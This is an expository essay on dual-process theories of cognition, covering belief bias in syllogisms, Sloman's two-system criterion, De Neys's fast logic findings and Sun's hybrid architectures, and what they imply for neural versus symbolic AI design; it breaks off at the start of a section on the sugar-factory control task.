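# Dual-process theories of explicit and implicit cognition, and what they imply for AI architectures

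## What dual-process theories claim, and why they bear on AI design

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that human thought runs on two kinds of process. A person can use the results of an implicit process but cannot report how it works. An explicit process works on contents that the person can state and deliberately change. The most familiar names for the pair are System 1, for fast, automatic, intuitive thinking, and System 2, for slow, deliberate, effortful thinking. The theories developed in the study of reasoning, learning and social judgement. Since the 1990s, some AI researchers have argued from them that if the mind needs two kinds of process, a machine with comparable abilities may need two kinds of component, a neural network for the intuitive work and a symbolic program for the rule-governed work. Others think one network can learn to do both.

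Crossing a road involves both implicit and explicit processes. Someone who grew up in Paris looks left before stepping off the kerb, because the nearest cars come from the left. They do it without deciding to, and might have to act it out before they could say which way they look. In London, the nearest cars come from the right, and many crossings have "look right" painted on the road. When the Parisian visits, they read the words and look right, despite twenty years of looking left. But when their phone rings and distracts them, they look left again. After some months of living in London, they look right out of habit and no longer think of the words. A dual-process theory has to explain how the habit grows slowly, how the instruction works immediately, how the two compete, and how following the instruction eventually becomes a habit.

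### How psychologists drew the line

Psychologists have disagreed more about what separates the two kinds of thinking than about whether there are two. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James proposed to define reasoning by its ability to cope with novel data. Associative thinking, in his account, passes from one concrete thing to another that has accompanied or resembled it in the past, as when a dinner bell leads dogs and people to expect dinner. James called this "only reproductive" because it can return only what experience has already joined together. True reasoning is "productive". The reasoner meets an unfamiliar thing S, picks out one of its attributes, M, remembers that M brings P with it, and so expects P of S. To adapt one of his examples, someone who has never handled the pigment vermilion, but who thinks of it as a mercury compound, can conclude that it would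 be dangerous to swallow.

Some eighty years later, the evidence came from people's mistakes. Peter Wason, a British psychologist, showed people four cards bearing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other, and Wason asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 can break the rule. Typically fewer than one person in ten chooses those two. The usual mistakes are to choose A and 3, the cards the rule mentions, or A alone. In the mid-1970s Wason and his former student Jonathan Evans proposed that one process selects the cards and another produces the reasons people give for their choice. A follow-up experiment gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was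 correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to justify whichever solution they had received, and they were confident in their reasons.

Evans (2016), in *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, credits Wason's experiments with leading to the first dual-process theory of reasoning. In the 1980s Evans developed it into a two-stage theory, in which a heuristic process picks out what seems relevant and an analytic process then reasons about that selection. Careful reasoning can therefore start from a biased sample without the reasoner noticing. Arthur Reber's work on implicit learning, which he reviewed in 1989, similarly showed that people can learn and use regularities they can't state. The important distinction for all three psychologists was between what people can report about their own thinking and what they can't.

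In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky distinguished a conscious rule interpreter from an intuitive processor by the kind of computation each performs. The rule interpreter follows step-by-step instructions in language, such as a law, a work procedure or a method from a physics textbook. He argued that cultures put knowledge in this form so that different people, including novices, can apply it reliably. The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and nearly every other skill. He believed it is a neural network whose workings can't be described exactly by rules in ordinary concepts. In *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (1996), Steven Sloman described the contrast in terms AI researchers could use almost directly. One system is associative, and its computations reflect similarity and closeness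 in time. The other operates on symbolic structures that contain variables. Sloman added that the two systems can simultaneously give different answers to the same problem.

By the end of the twentieth century there were about a dozen dual-process theories. Keith Stanovich gathered them into one table in 1999 and labelled its two columns System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich explain in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that the labels were meant to be neutral among the theories. Stanovich and Richard West used them again in an article in 2000. In *In Two Minds*, Evans (2003) added an evolutionary account in which System 1 is old and shared with other animals, while System 2 is recent and distinctively human. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) then introduced the labels to a general audience. Evans and Stanovich have since come to regret such tables, because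 readers assumed that the features in each column always occurred together, so that any fast process must also be unconscious, associative and prone to error.

### Three contrasts under one pair of labels

The terms System 1 and System 2 refer to at least three contrasts: fast versus slow thinking, unreportable versus reportable, and associative versus symbolic. Researchers dispute whether these contrasts coincide in people. Evans and Stanovich themselves treat speed, consciousness and the use of rules as only typical correlates of the distinction. They define deliberate thinking as thinking that draws on working memory and allows a person to entertain a supposition without mistaking it for a belief.

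The contrasts differ in how much they imply for machine design, and speed implies very little. A pocket calculator manipulates symbols by rule and is faster than anyone's intuition, while a neural network that has to run a thousand times before it produces an answer is slow. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, classes language models as "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce their output one piece at a time and can write out intermediate steps, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. Both kinds are purely neural networks. Roitman offers the labels as a conceptual analogy, and they work well enough for sorting models by cost and delay, but a reader who took them to mean "symbolic" and "associative" would get the architecture wrong.

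Whether people can report a mental process does not determine its architecture either. For decades, cognitive scientists generally assumed that fluent speakers unconsciously apply the rules of grammar, and expert physicists the rules of physics. Smolensky calls this the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis and rejects it, but it is coherent, and if it were true, some of the least reportable processes in the mind would be symbolic. A person can describe a process only if the mechanisms of speech and memory have access to it. That access depends on how the parts of the system are connected, so it leaves open how each part works internally.

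The contrast between associative and symbolic processing is different, because it concerns what the representations are and which operations apply to them. Associative processing is driven by similarity and by what has occurred together in past experience. Symbolic processing applies rules to discrete symbols according to their form, whatever they stand for. If human thought needs both, a designer has reason to ask whether a machine needs both, and where each should go.

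Even this contrast is less clear than it looks. In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) replied to Sloman that the distinction was too loose and needed explicit models of each kind of processing. Evans, himself a dual-process theorist, had a similar worry about the phrase "rule-based", because any automatic system that a computer can model can be described as following rules in some sense. A neural network, for example, runs on equations, which are rules. For the contrast to be useful in a debate about architecture, "following a rule" has to mean something narrower.

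### Following a rule and fitting one

Any orderly behaviour fits some rule. A falling stone fits the law of gravitation, and nobody supposes that the stone consults it. A cook with a recipe is at the other extreme: the recipe lies on the counter, and the cook adds two eggs because the recipe lists two eggs. The essay *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* asks where a cyclist belongs between them. According to a formula from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, riding properly means turning the handlebars so that

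curvature of the path ∝ angle of unbalance / speed²

Few cyclists could state this formula. Like the stone, they may simply have bodies and nervous systems arranged so that the formula comes out true, or they may be following it unconsciously, as a cook can follow a recipe without being conscious of it. Watching them ride will not show which explanation is right.

In the sense that matters for architecture, a person or machine follows a rule when a represented rule causes the behaviour. Three tests help to detect this.

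One test is whether the behaviour extends to arbitrary new content. The relevant rules contain variables, which are placeholders that can stand for any item. Someone who has understood "say the word twice" can do it with "blicket", or with a word from a language they have never heard. A system that has only stored many doubled words will manage words that resemble the stored ones and do worse as the words get stranger. This is a stricter form of James's criterion of novelty. It can be hard to decide how new the content must be, particularly for a model whose training text includes much of the internet, and success on mildly unfamiliar items proves little.

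Another test is whether an instruction changes the behaviour at once. A cook who is told to leave out the salt will make the next dish without it. A cyclist who is told that a mechanic has reversed the steering, so that turning the handlebars left sends the wheel right, will understand but still fall off. If the behaviour changes immediately, it depends on something that an instruction can replace. Failure is harder to interpret, because a system may be following rules that instructions can't change. Unconscious rules of grammar, if speakers do apply them, are an example.

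The most demanding test is whether the system's behaviour depends on an internal state that represents the rule or variable. Changing that state, and nothing else, should change the behaviour in the way the altered rule predicts. If a cook is following a recipe, for example, editing the recipe should change the dish accordingly. Finding a state that correlates with the rule is not enough, because the behaviour may not depend on it. In an artificial network, researchers can record the activity of the units, overwrite part of it and observe the output, which is far more than a psychologist can do with a living brain.

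None of these tests depends on what a system consists of, so a neural network could in principle pass all of them. Passing shows that the system represents a rule, but not whether it needs a separate symbolic part to do so.

### Neural networks, in brief

A neural network is a large collection of simple computing units with connections between them. Each unit carries a number, its activation, and each connection has an adjustable strength, its weight. In the common design that Smolensky describes, a unit adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes the total through a nonlinear function:

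a_j = f( Σ_i w_ij a_i )

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit i to unit j, and f is the function. The input sets the activations at one end of the network and the output appears at the other, usually with layers of "hidden" units in between. The weights store what the network has learned and play the role of the program in a conventional computer, although no programmer writes them.

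Training sets them, most often by backpropagation. For each example, the training program measures the error E in the network's output and works backwards through the connections to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

change in w = −η ∂E/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Learning of this kind, by gradual changes to the weights, is in-weight learning. It has something of the character of habit, in that it builds up over a great many examples and usually offers no one moment at which the rule went in.

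A transformer is a network design for sequences such as text. Its characteristic operation is attention: each position in the sequence takes in information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes afresh from the content of the sequence. A language model is a network, nowadays usually a transformer, that learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. The probability of a whole output y, given an input x, is therefore a product over its tokens:

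p(y | x) = ∏_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Language models can also pick up a new task from examples or instructions in the input, without any change to their weights. The effects of this in-context learning last only as long as the relevant text remains in the input. Researchers can deliberately develop this kind of ability through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, and the weights then hold, in effect, a procedure for learning.

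The London visitor's twenty years in Paris resemble what a network stores in its weights, and the painted words resemble an instruction in its context. This resemblance does not show that a network which obeys an instruction represents it as a rule, and the debate about architecture depends on whether it does.

### Ron Sun's argument for hybrid systems

In *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun uses dual-process psychology to argue for hybrid AI systems, which have separate neural and symbolic components. Sun has worked on such systems since the 1990s. He starts from the familiar argument that neural and symbolic models should be combined because their strengths are complementary. Neural networks have long had trouble with some kinds of extrapolation, abstraction and explanation, a complaint that goes back at least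 to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988.

There are so many ways to combine neural networks with symbolic processing that it is hard to choose among them. A volume that Sun edited with L. Bookman in 1994 listed several. An engineer can design a specialised network whose structure carries out symbolic reasoning, embed symbolic processing in an ordinary network, connect separate neural and symbolic modules, or build a symbolic architecture that uses networks as parts. Modules can be tightly or loosely coupled, and large or small. Many of the resulting designs seem to Sun ad hoc or fitted to a single task. As a principle for choosing among them, he proposes copying the architecture of the human mind, as far as psychology and neuroscience have worked it out.

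Two hypotheses describe that architecture. The dual representation hypothesis is that the mind has two levels, which encode somewhat similar content in different forms. The explicit level uses symbols, while the implicit level uses subsymbolic representations, Smolensky's term for patterns of numerical activity too fine-grained to match words or ordinary concepts one to one. The different forms need different mechanisms, and Sun thinks this also explains why people have much more conscious access to the explicit level. The synergy hypothesis adds that the two levels can work together and make up for each other's weaknesses, which Sun suspects is at least part of why evolution produced both. Together, the hypotheses favour a system of several modules with more than one kind of representation. Sun's own cognitive architecture, CLARION, has that form. It is a general computer model of the mind's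 lasting structure.

Sun disputes the popular version of the theory. He argues that intuition is not always faster than reasoning. His simulations suggest that it generally is for procedural knowledge (how to do things) but generally is not for declarative knowledge (facts). He also considers it too strong to call intuition "automatic", because people can sometimes control it consciously. He rejects Evans and Kahneman's view that System 1 supplies a default answer, which System 2 occasionally corrects. In his view, explicit thinking may be at work from the start, and the two levels can interact in complicated ways. He prefers to ask more mechanical questions about a given process, such as how much information it takes in, how incomplete that information is and how many cycles of processing it needs.

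These corrections make the psychology more believable, but they leave the argument for hybrids almost entirely dependent on the dual representation hypothesis, which seems to be its weakest part. Much of the evidence Sun cites, from research on implicit learning and implicit memory, shows that people use knowledge they cannot report. The hypothesis, however, is about how the mind encodes knowledge. Using this evidence to support it requires assuming that reportable knowledge is symbolic, and a defender of neural networks could object that a reportable rule might be another pattern of activity in the same network that handles everything else. Sun acknowledges in a note that not everyone accepts two separate levels, and that their representations and mechanisms are still under investigation.

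Sun presents dual processes as a requirement for models that aim at psychological realism, but he allows that people who only want a working application may not share that aim. He offers them the more modest argument that a system may be easier to understand and communicate with if it resembles people. The synergy hypothesis suits their purpose better, since engineers can test it without settling anything about the brain. If a network and a symbolic program perform better together than either does alone, that is a reason to combine them, though it would not show that the mind works that way or that no single network could do as well.

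### Separate modules, one network, or a matter of degree

Sun proposes an architecture with separate neural and symbolic modules. Smolensky had already considered this approach in 1988. He granted that it might be useful in practice but thought it raised awkward questions. How would the two formalisms communicate? How would such a system change with experience, as intuition takes over from conscious rules? Why are people so unreliable at logic, if they have a component that does it exactly? And how would this approach explain a brain's ability to apply a rule?

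Smolensky preferred to build the rule interpreter inside the network, so that one network can work in two ways. In the London crossing example, a network that can process language encodes the sentence "if you are at the kerb, look right" as a pattern of activity and stores it. When the network next encounters a kerb, part of that pattern reappears. Because network memories can recover a whole pattern from a fragment, the rest of the sentence comes back too, including the action, and the same machinery that understands language carries the action out. Each crossing is also a training example. The weights gradually come to link kerbs directly with looking right, until the direct route finishes before the network can retrieve the sentence. In this account, practice turns a rule into a habit without copying anything from one module to another. The account also explains why the rule fades from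 consciousness if, as he assumed, people are conscious only of large patterns of activity that stay stable for a relatively long time. A rule has to stay active while the network interprets it, but the direct route produces no such lasting pattern.

Smolensky's 1988 proposal was a sketch, and he admitted that nobody could yet build a network with the necessary command of language. That obstacle has largely gone, since language models now routinely follow written instructions. Tests of rule following are meant to determine whether they do so by something like the mechanism he described or by a very large number of associations that happen to give the right results.

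The remaining answer is that there is only one kind of process, which varies by degree. Magda Osman has argued that a single system can account for the evidence behind dual processes. In her framework, thinking that looks intuitive and thinking that looks deliberate differ in the graded properties of the representations they use, much as a faint memory differs from a vivid one. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer also defend a single-process view, arguing that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich reply to the first argument that people can deliberate slowly and carefully or quickly and casually. We should therefore expect a continuum within deliberate thinking, and it doesn't abolish the difference between deliberate and autonomous thinking. They reply to the second that even if intuition and deliberation both follow rules, this has no bearing on whether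 they come from the same mechanism. Both replies seem right, but they rebut only the claim that there must be a single process and don't show that there are two.

A theory can propose two kinds of process without proposing two modules. Evans and Stanovich dropped the labels System 1 and System 2 and returned to Type 1 and Type 2 processes, largely because "system" wrongly suggests two particular places in the brain. A psychologist could accept their account in full and still expect a single trained network to carry out both types of process.

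The answers lead to different expectations. If the modules are separate, disabling the symbolic module should leave intuition mostly intact, and a purely neural system should keep failing at some tasks however long it is trained. If one network works in two ways, both abilities should appear without any symbolic component, but an experimenter should be able to separate them, for example by changing the instructions while keeping the weights fixed. A single graded process should show no such sharp separation, only a gradual shift from one kind of performance to the other as experience or difficulty changes. Test scores alone will rarely decide between these accounts because, as Smolensky pointed out, neural networks and conventional computers can simulate each other, so a model of either kind may reproduce the same human data. Researchers also have to find out which internal states produce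 the behaviour.

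## Syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict

A syllogism draws a conclusion about two categories from premises that link each of them to a third. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and that depends only on the argument's form. Whether anyone believes the conclusion is a separate matter, so psychologists can set logic and belief against each other. Take these premises:

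No addictive things are cheap.
Some cigarettes are cheap.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive. If any of the cheap cigarettes were addictive, it would be a cheap addictive thing, which the first premise rules out. The argument is valid, though few people believe its conclusion. It is true that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the same premises, though someone may be tempted to conclude it. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could still be true, yet every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

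Belief bias is the tendency to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones, regardless of whether they are valid. Dual-process theorists have used it as a test case because the two kinds of process seem to lead to different answers. Knowledge about cigarettes, for example, comes to mind by association, while checking whether a syllogism about them is valid means ignoring that knowledge and attending to the argument's form.

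### How people judge the four combinations

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave each of 24 students four arguments, one for each combination of valid or invalid logic with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. The premises appeared in short prose passages on topics such as police dogs or smoking. The students had to assume the passage was true and answer yes if the conclusion necessarily followed. All the premises had the form "no A are B" or "some A are B". These statements mean the same with A and B swapped, so reading them backwards, as people often do with "all A are B", could not cause errors.

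A second experiment, with 64 students, checked whether the prose passages or the request to explain each answer had caused the bias. Neither made a detectable difference. A third, with 32 students, used rearranged premises to rule out a strategy of matching the word "some", and its instructions put more stress on logical necessity. These are the percentages of people who accepted each kind of argument:

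| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Both logic and belief affected the answers, and the two effects interacted. In Experiment 2, believability raised acceptance of valid arguments by 24 percentage points and of invalid arguments by 53. The other experiments showed the same pattern, although in Experiment 3 the interaction fell just short of statistical significance.

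Psychologists have two main explanations for the interaction. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call them selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. According to selective scrutiny, people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only if they disagree. According to misinterpreted necessity, people don't fully grasp that a conclusion can be consistent with the premises without following from them, so they rely on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion.

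Evans and colleagues had recorded some students thinking aloud, and these recordings count against selective scrutiny. If selective scrutiny were right, people should turn to the premises much more often after reading an unbelievable conclusion. But the share of recordings in which students mentioned the conclusion and neither premise was 43% for believable conclusions and only slightly lower, 38%, for unbelievable ones. Even students who worked forwards from the premises showed belief bias, accepting 54% of the invalid but believable conclusions and rejecting 30% of the valid but unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues therefore preferred either misinterpreted necessity or the more mundane explanation that their "unbelievable" conclusions weren't unbelievable enough. Other people had rated these only about a point below the middle of a seven-point believability scale, but had rated the believable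 ones close to the top.

The bias could evidently affect a student on one problem and not on another. In Experiment 3, every student judged two problems with valid but unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted one of the conclusions, nine accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that logical and nonlogical processes compete within each person. Two considerations are certainly competing, but it is much harder to tell from yes-or-no answers whether they compete in different formats.

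### Two answers at the same time

In his 1996 article, Sloman proposed a more demanding sign of two systems. He argued that if someone holds two contradictory responses to a problem at the same time, separate systems must have produced them. Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-System Hypothesis*, reconstructs the argument: a single reasoning system can't give contradictory outputs for one input, so a person who has both outputs must have more than one system. Sloman uses "belief" broadly to include any inclination towards a response, even one too weak to act on.

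The model for his criterion is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring the lines doesn't make the illusion go away. Sloman finds the same stubbornness in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? More than 80% of people in some versions chose the second description. But if T stands for "bank teller" and F for "feminist", then

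P(T and F) ≤ P(T)

because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sloman can follow this proof and still feel that the fuller description is more likely. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote of a little homunculus in his head that kept jumping up and down and shouting that Linda couldn't just be a bank teller.

In another of Sloman's examples, people learned that every piece of electronic equipment has a certain obscure property, then judged how likely it was that every piece of audio equipment has it. Their average answer was 0.89. For kitchen appliances it was 0.76, even among people who said that all kitchen appliances are electronic. In interviews afterwards, they conceded that there was good reason to answer 1, but they also thought their lower answers were sensible, though they could not explain why.

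Gigerenzer and Regier replied that contradictory answers can have other causes. Some 30 to 40% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, a natural reading when the alternative says that she is. They are then comparing P(T and F) with P(T and not F), and the first can be larger without violating probability theory. In Wason's card task, the two answers may come from competing formal systems, since some choices that look like errors in propositional logic are sensible by Bayesian standards. In the three doors problem, a game show host opens a losing door and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Two answers are compelling because whether switching helps depends on unstated assumptions about how the host chooses which door to open.

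A similar objection applies to belief bias itself. As Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, point out, the contrast between logic and belief is unnecessary in theories that generalise logic to probabilities. Define the uncertainty of a statement as one minus its probability. In a valid argument with two premises,

uncertainty of conclusion ≤ uncertainty of premise 1 + uncertainty of premise 2

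Someone who gives a probability of only 0.1 to "some cigarettes are not addictive" must therefore, to be consistent, have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 0.9. They may reject the conclusion because they reject the premises, which is rational outside a laboratory. But in the laboratory, students were instructed to assume that the premises were true, and 70% of those who reasoned forwards from them accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusions. So doubt about the premises probably explains some but not most of the rejections.

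Mugg objects that none of Sloman's examples shows the two beliefs occurring at once. A person might hold one answer, then switch to the other after hearing the explanation. The equipment example also depends on an unstated premise, that all kitchen appliances are electronic, and anyone who thinks of a hand-cranked egg beater has reason to give an answer below 1. Sloman's evidence that the two beliefs persist together in the Linda example came from his own experience and that of five colleagues, who were not naive subjects.

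Later experiments partly answer this objection because they don't rely on introspection. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews studies of people who give the intuitive answer when it is incorrect. They typically take longer and feel less confident than when the intuitive answer agrees with logic, so the correct answer must have had some influence on them. A few studies have failed to find this effect. Simon Handley and his colleagues instead asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable, and people were slower and made more mistakes when its believability conflicted with its validity. People seem to process both answers even when the task requires only one.

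### Answering the same question twice

Dual-process theories differ on when intuition and deliberation begin. In a default-interventionist theory, such as Evans and Stanovich's or Kahneman's, intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation may later correct. In a parallel theory, such as Sloman's, both processes start together. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* presents evidence for a parallel theory, based on how long people spend inspecting the parts of a syllogism.

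Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that people make more errors under time pressure. They gave one group only two seconds to judge each argument. The result fits the default-interventionist account, but it does not show that people who reason correctly think of the wrong answer first. Those people might have started with the logic and needed time to finish.

Valerie Thompson and her colleagues devised a more direct test, the two-response method. People give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. In Thompson's experiments, people spent little time on the second attempt and hardly ever changed their minds. This suggested that those who ended up correct had been correct from the start. But they might have ignored the instruction to give the first answer that came to mind and thought carefully before responding.

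Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tried to close that loophole. They used syllogisms and also base-rate problems, in which a person comes from a group of, say, 995 engineers and 5 boxers and the only description of them is "strong". The stereotype suggests a boxer, the numbers an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a boxer are

(5 / 995) × P(strong | boxer) / P(strong | engineer)

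so strength would have to be more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers before "boxer" became the better answer.

The premises of each syllogism appeared on the screen one at a time, for two seconds each, before the conclusion joined them. In one experiment people then had three seconds to choose yes or no. Bago and De Neys had set this deadline by asking a separate group just to read the problems and click on any answer, which took slightly under three seconds on average. After the first answer people rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw the whole problem again without a time limit, gave a final answer and rated their confidence again. Another experiment replaced the deadline with a second task that occupied working memory during the first answer, another imposed both, and another only told people to be quick. The results hardly varied between the four.

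What matters is the proportion of correct final answers that were already correct the first time:

(correct both times) / (correct both times + corrected on the second attempt)

On the default-interventionist account, people's first answers should almost never be correct when intuition and logic conflict, apart from lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys frequently found correct first answers. After reviewing this and later work, De Neys concludes that people can correct an intuitive error by thinking it over, but rarely do. More often than not, those who reach the correct answer have it before they deliberate. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy across a range of classic problems from 62% to 52%. This is a meaningful drop, but much smaller than one would expect if correct answers depended on slow thought.

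The proportion is hard to interpret by itself because someone who clicks at random on one of two answers will be right half the time. But Bago and De Neys found that people gave the correct first answers quickly and with high confidence, which is unusual for guesses. I am more concerned that the premises of the syllogisms were on the screen for up to four seconds before the deadline began to count, since people can immediately see what follows from "all dogs have four legs, puppies are dogs". The second task should have limited any head start, but De Neys accepts that no experiment can completely exclude deliberation, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds pass before deliberation begins.

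Even with that reservation, logic does not always seem to need slow thought. An adult may have met simple arguments so often that the right response has become a habit, like the London visitor's, or the response may come from a symbolic process that is fast.

De Neys adds a conceptual problem for both kinds of theory. A default-interventionist theory has to explain what triggers deliberation. If the trigger is a conflict between the intuitive answer and the deliberate one, deliberation must have produced its answer before it was triggered. A parallel theory avoids this by keeping deliberation on all the time, but that wastes effort on easy problems, and the fast process has to wait for the slow one before their answers can be compared. In his revised model, intuition generates both answers, with different strengths. If one is much stronger, the person gives it. If the two intuitions are close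 in strength, the resulting uncertainty prompts deliberation.

### Which features belong together

Fast logical reasoning does not fit easily with any theory that links speed to association and slowness to rules. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, and a strict two-type theory allows only two of them. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that theorists had not shown that the features assigned to each type occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in 2018 about intention, awareness, efficiency and control. For instance, a practised driver brakes on purpose but with almost no effort.

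Computer models can also mix the features. Gigerenzer and Regier give the example of a Bayesian belief network, a program that calculates how the probabilities of many statements depend on one another. It satisfies many soft constraints at once, which Sloman treats as a mark of association, but it also explicitly applies the rules of probability to statements written in symbols.

Evans and Stanovich define deliberate thinking by working memory and supposition alone, and their definition survives these objections. It suits belief bias well, because the cigarette problem requires people to suppose that no addictive things are cheap while knowing that some are. *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006) supports the role of working memory with an experiment in which a demanding second task hampered correct reasoning when belief conflicted with logic, but not when belief pointed to the correct answer.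 Bago and De Neys's results suggest that working memory is often unnecessary even in cases of conflict, so it may help only some people with some problems. The definition leaves open whether people hold their suppositions as symbols or as patterns of activity in a network.

### Belief and deliberation in language models

Language models let us test whether a single network can show the same conflict. In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave several models syllogisms and Wason's card task. Like people, the models answered more accurately when the content of a problem agreed with its logic. Early models also made other errors that people make. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, frequently priced the ball at 10 cents, as many people do. The correct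 answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

Many current models can reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can set how much they do this. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The models made 21,600 choices in total in a simulated online grocery store. In some trials the shop was ordinary, and in others it either preselected a product or displayed a social cue in favour of one.

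Both kinds of nudge worked. More reasoning weakened the effect of preselected products, mostly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of social cues, mostly in the smaller ones. This counts against the assumption that more deliberation will remove whatever biases a model has, although it doesn't test belief bias, because choosing groceries has no logically valid answer. A model that reasons more may give more weight to other shoppers' choices because it can use them as a premise, whereas a preselected product gives it little to reason about.

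The comparison also shows that two patterns of behaviour can arise without adding a symbolic component. Changing the reasoning setting was enough to alter which influences prevailed. Halimeh and colleagues claim only that the models' behaviour resembles System 1 and System 2, and do not address whether the models contain matching mechanisms.

### Whether the conflict needs two kinds of representation

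Sloman's criterion relies on the assumption that one system gives one answer, which is not true of a system with graded outputs. A language model asked whether an argument is valid might assign a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". Under Sloman's broad definition of belief, these simultaneous inclinations towards contradictory answers would meet the criterion, even though one network produced both in a single calculation.

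The interaction between logic and belief doesn't require two formats either. Suppose that people feel how strong an argument is on a single scale, and accept it if its strength exceeds some threshold c. If strength varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and has the usual bell-shaped distribution, then

P(accept) = Φ((μ − c) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let valid arguments feel stronger on average, and let people set a lower threshold for conclusions they believe. This reproduces the acceptance rates that Evans and colleagues found, provided that the spread is about 1.6 to 2 times as large for valid arguments as for invalid ones. The fit proves nothing about people, because the model has enough adjustable numbers to match any four percentages of this kind. But it does mean that the percentages can't prove the opposite.

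In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) looked for evidence about representations in the organisation of word knowledge. They built one network of words from free associations, another from dictionary definitions and a third from category relations such as "a neurologist is a kind of doctor". The three networks had distinct structures when built from human data, but not when built from the data of two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gender stereotypes were also consistently weaker in the human definition and category networks than in the human association network, while the models showed no consistent pattern.

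This is weak evidence that people organise associative and definitional knowledge differently, because the human data came from different sources. Thousands of volunteers supplied the associations, whereas the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database of English. Reference works differ from spontaneous associations for many reasons besides how human memory is structured. Each model, by contrast, supplied its own associations, definitions and categories.

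A more telling experiment would alter what a network encodes about validity, leave its knowledge of cigarettes unchanged, and test whether its answers change only where the logic requires.

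## Controlling a simulated sugar factory: the CLARION architecture

In the 1980s, the British psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent devised a task that reveals how intuition and explicit knowledge develop with practice. Experiments with syllogisms reveal little about this, because judging a syllogism takes only seconds. In Berry and Broadbent's task, a person runs an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. On each trial they choose how many workers to employ, then see how much sugar the factory makes. They know the production target, but not how output depends on the workforce.

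Workforce and output each have twelve levels. The program calculates the new output P from the workforce W, the previous output P1 and some random noise N:

P = 2W − P1 + N

N is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and results below 1 become 1, while those above 12 become 12. The −P1 term makes output hard to control. Suppose that output is 4 and the target is 8. Hiring 8, the obvious choice, gives 16 − 4 = 12. Keeping the workforce at 8 then gives 16 − 12 = 4, and then 12 again. Without noise, a constant workforce makes output jump back and forth indefinitely, because the equation implies that P − W = −(P1 − W). Someone who sees the same workforce produce 12 and then 4 might reasonably conclude that the workforce hardly matters.

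A simple way to control the factory is to choose the workforce halfway between the current output P1 and the target T. Substituting W = (P1 + T)/2 into the equation gives P = T + N. With output at 4 and a target of 8, a workforce of 6 gives 12 − 4 = 8 before noise. If the gap between output and target is odd, no workforce level is exactly halfway, and rounding puts the output one level off target before noise.

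The experimenters count any output within one level of the target as a success. Choosing at random succeeds on 11 to 14% of trials, unless the target is near an end of the scale. The halfway rule always succeeds when the gap is even and succeeds two-thirds of the time when it is odd. Even and odd gaps are equally common in the long run, so someone who always followed the rule would succeed on about 83% of trials.

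### Skill without the equation

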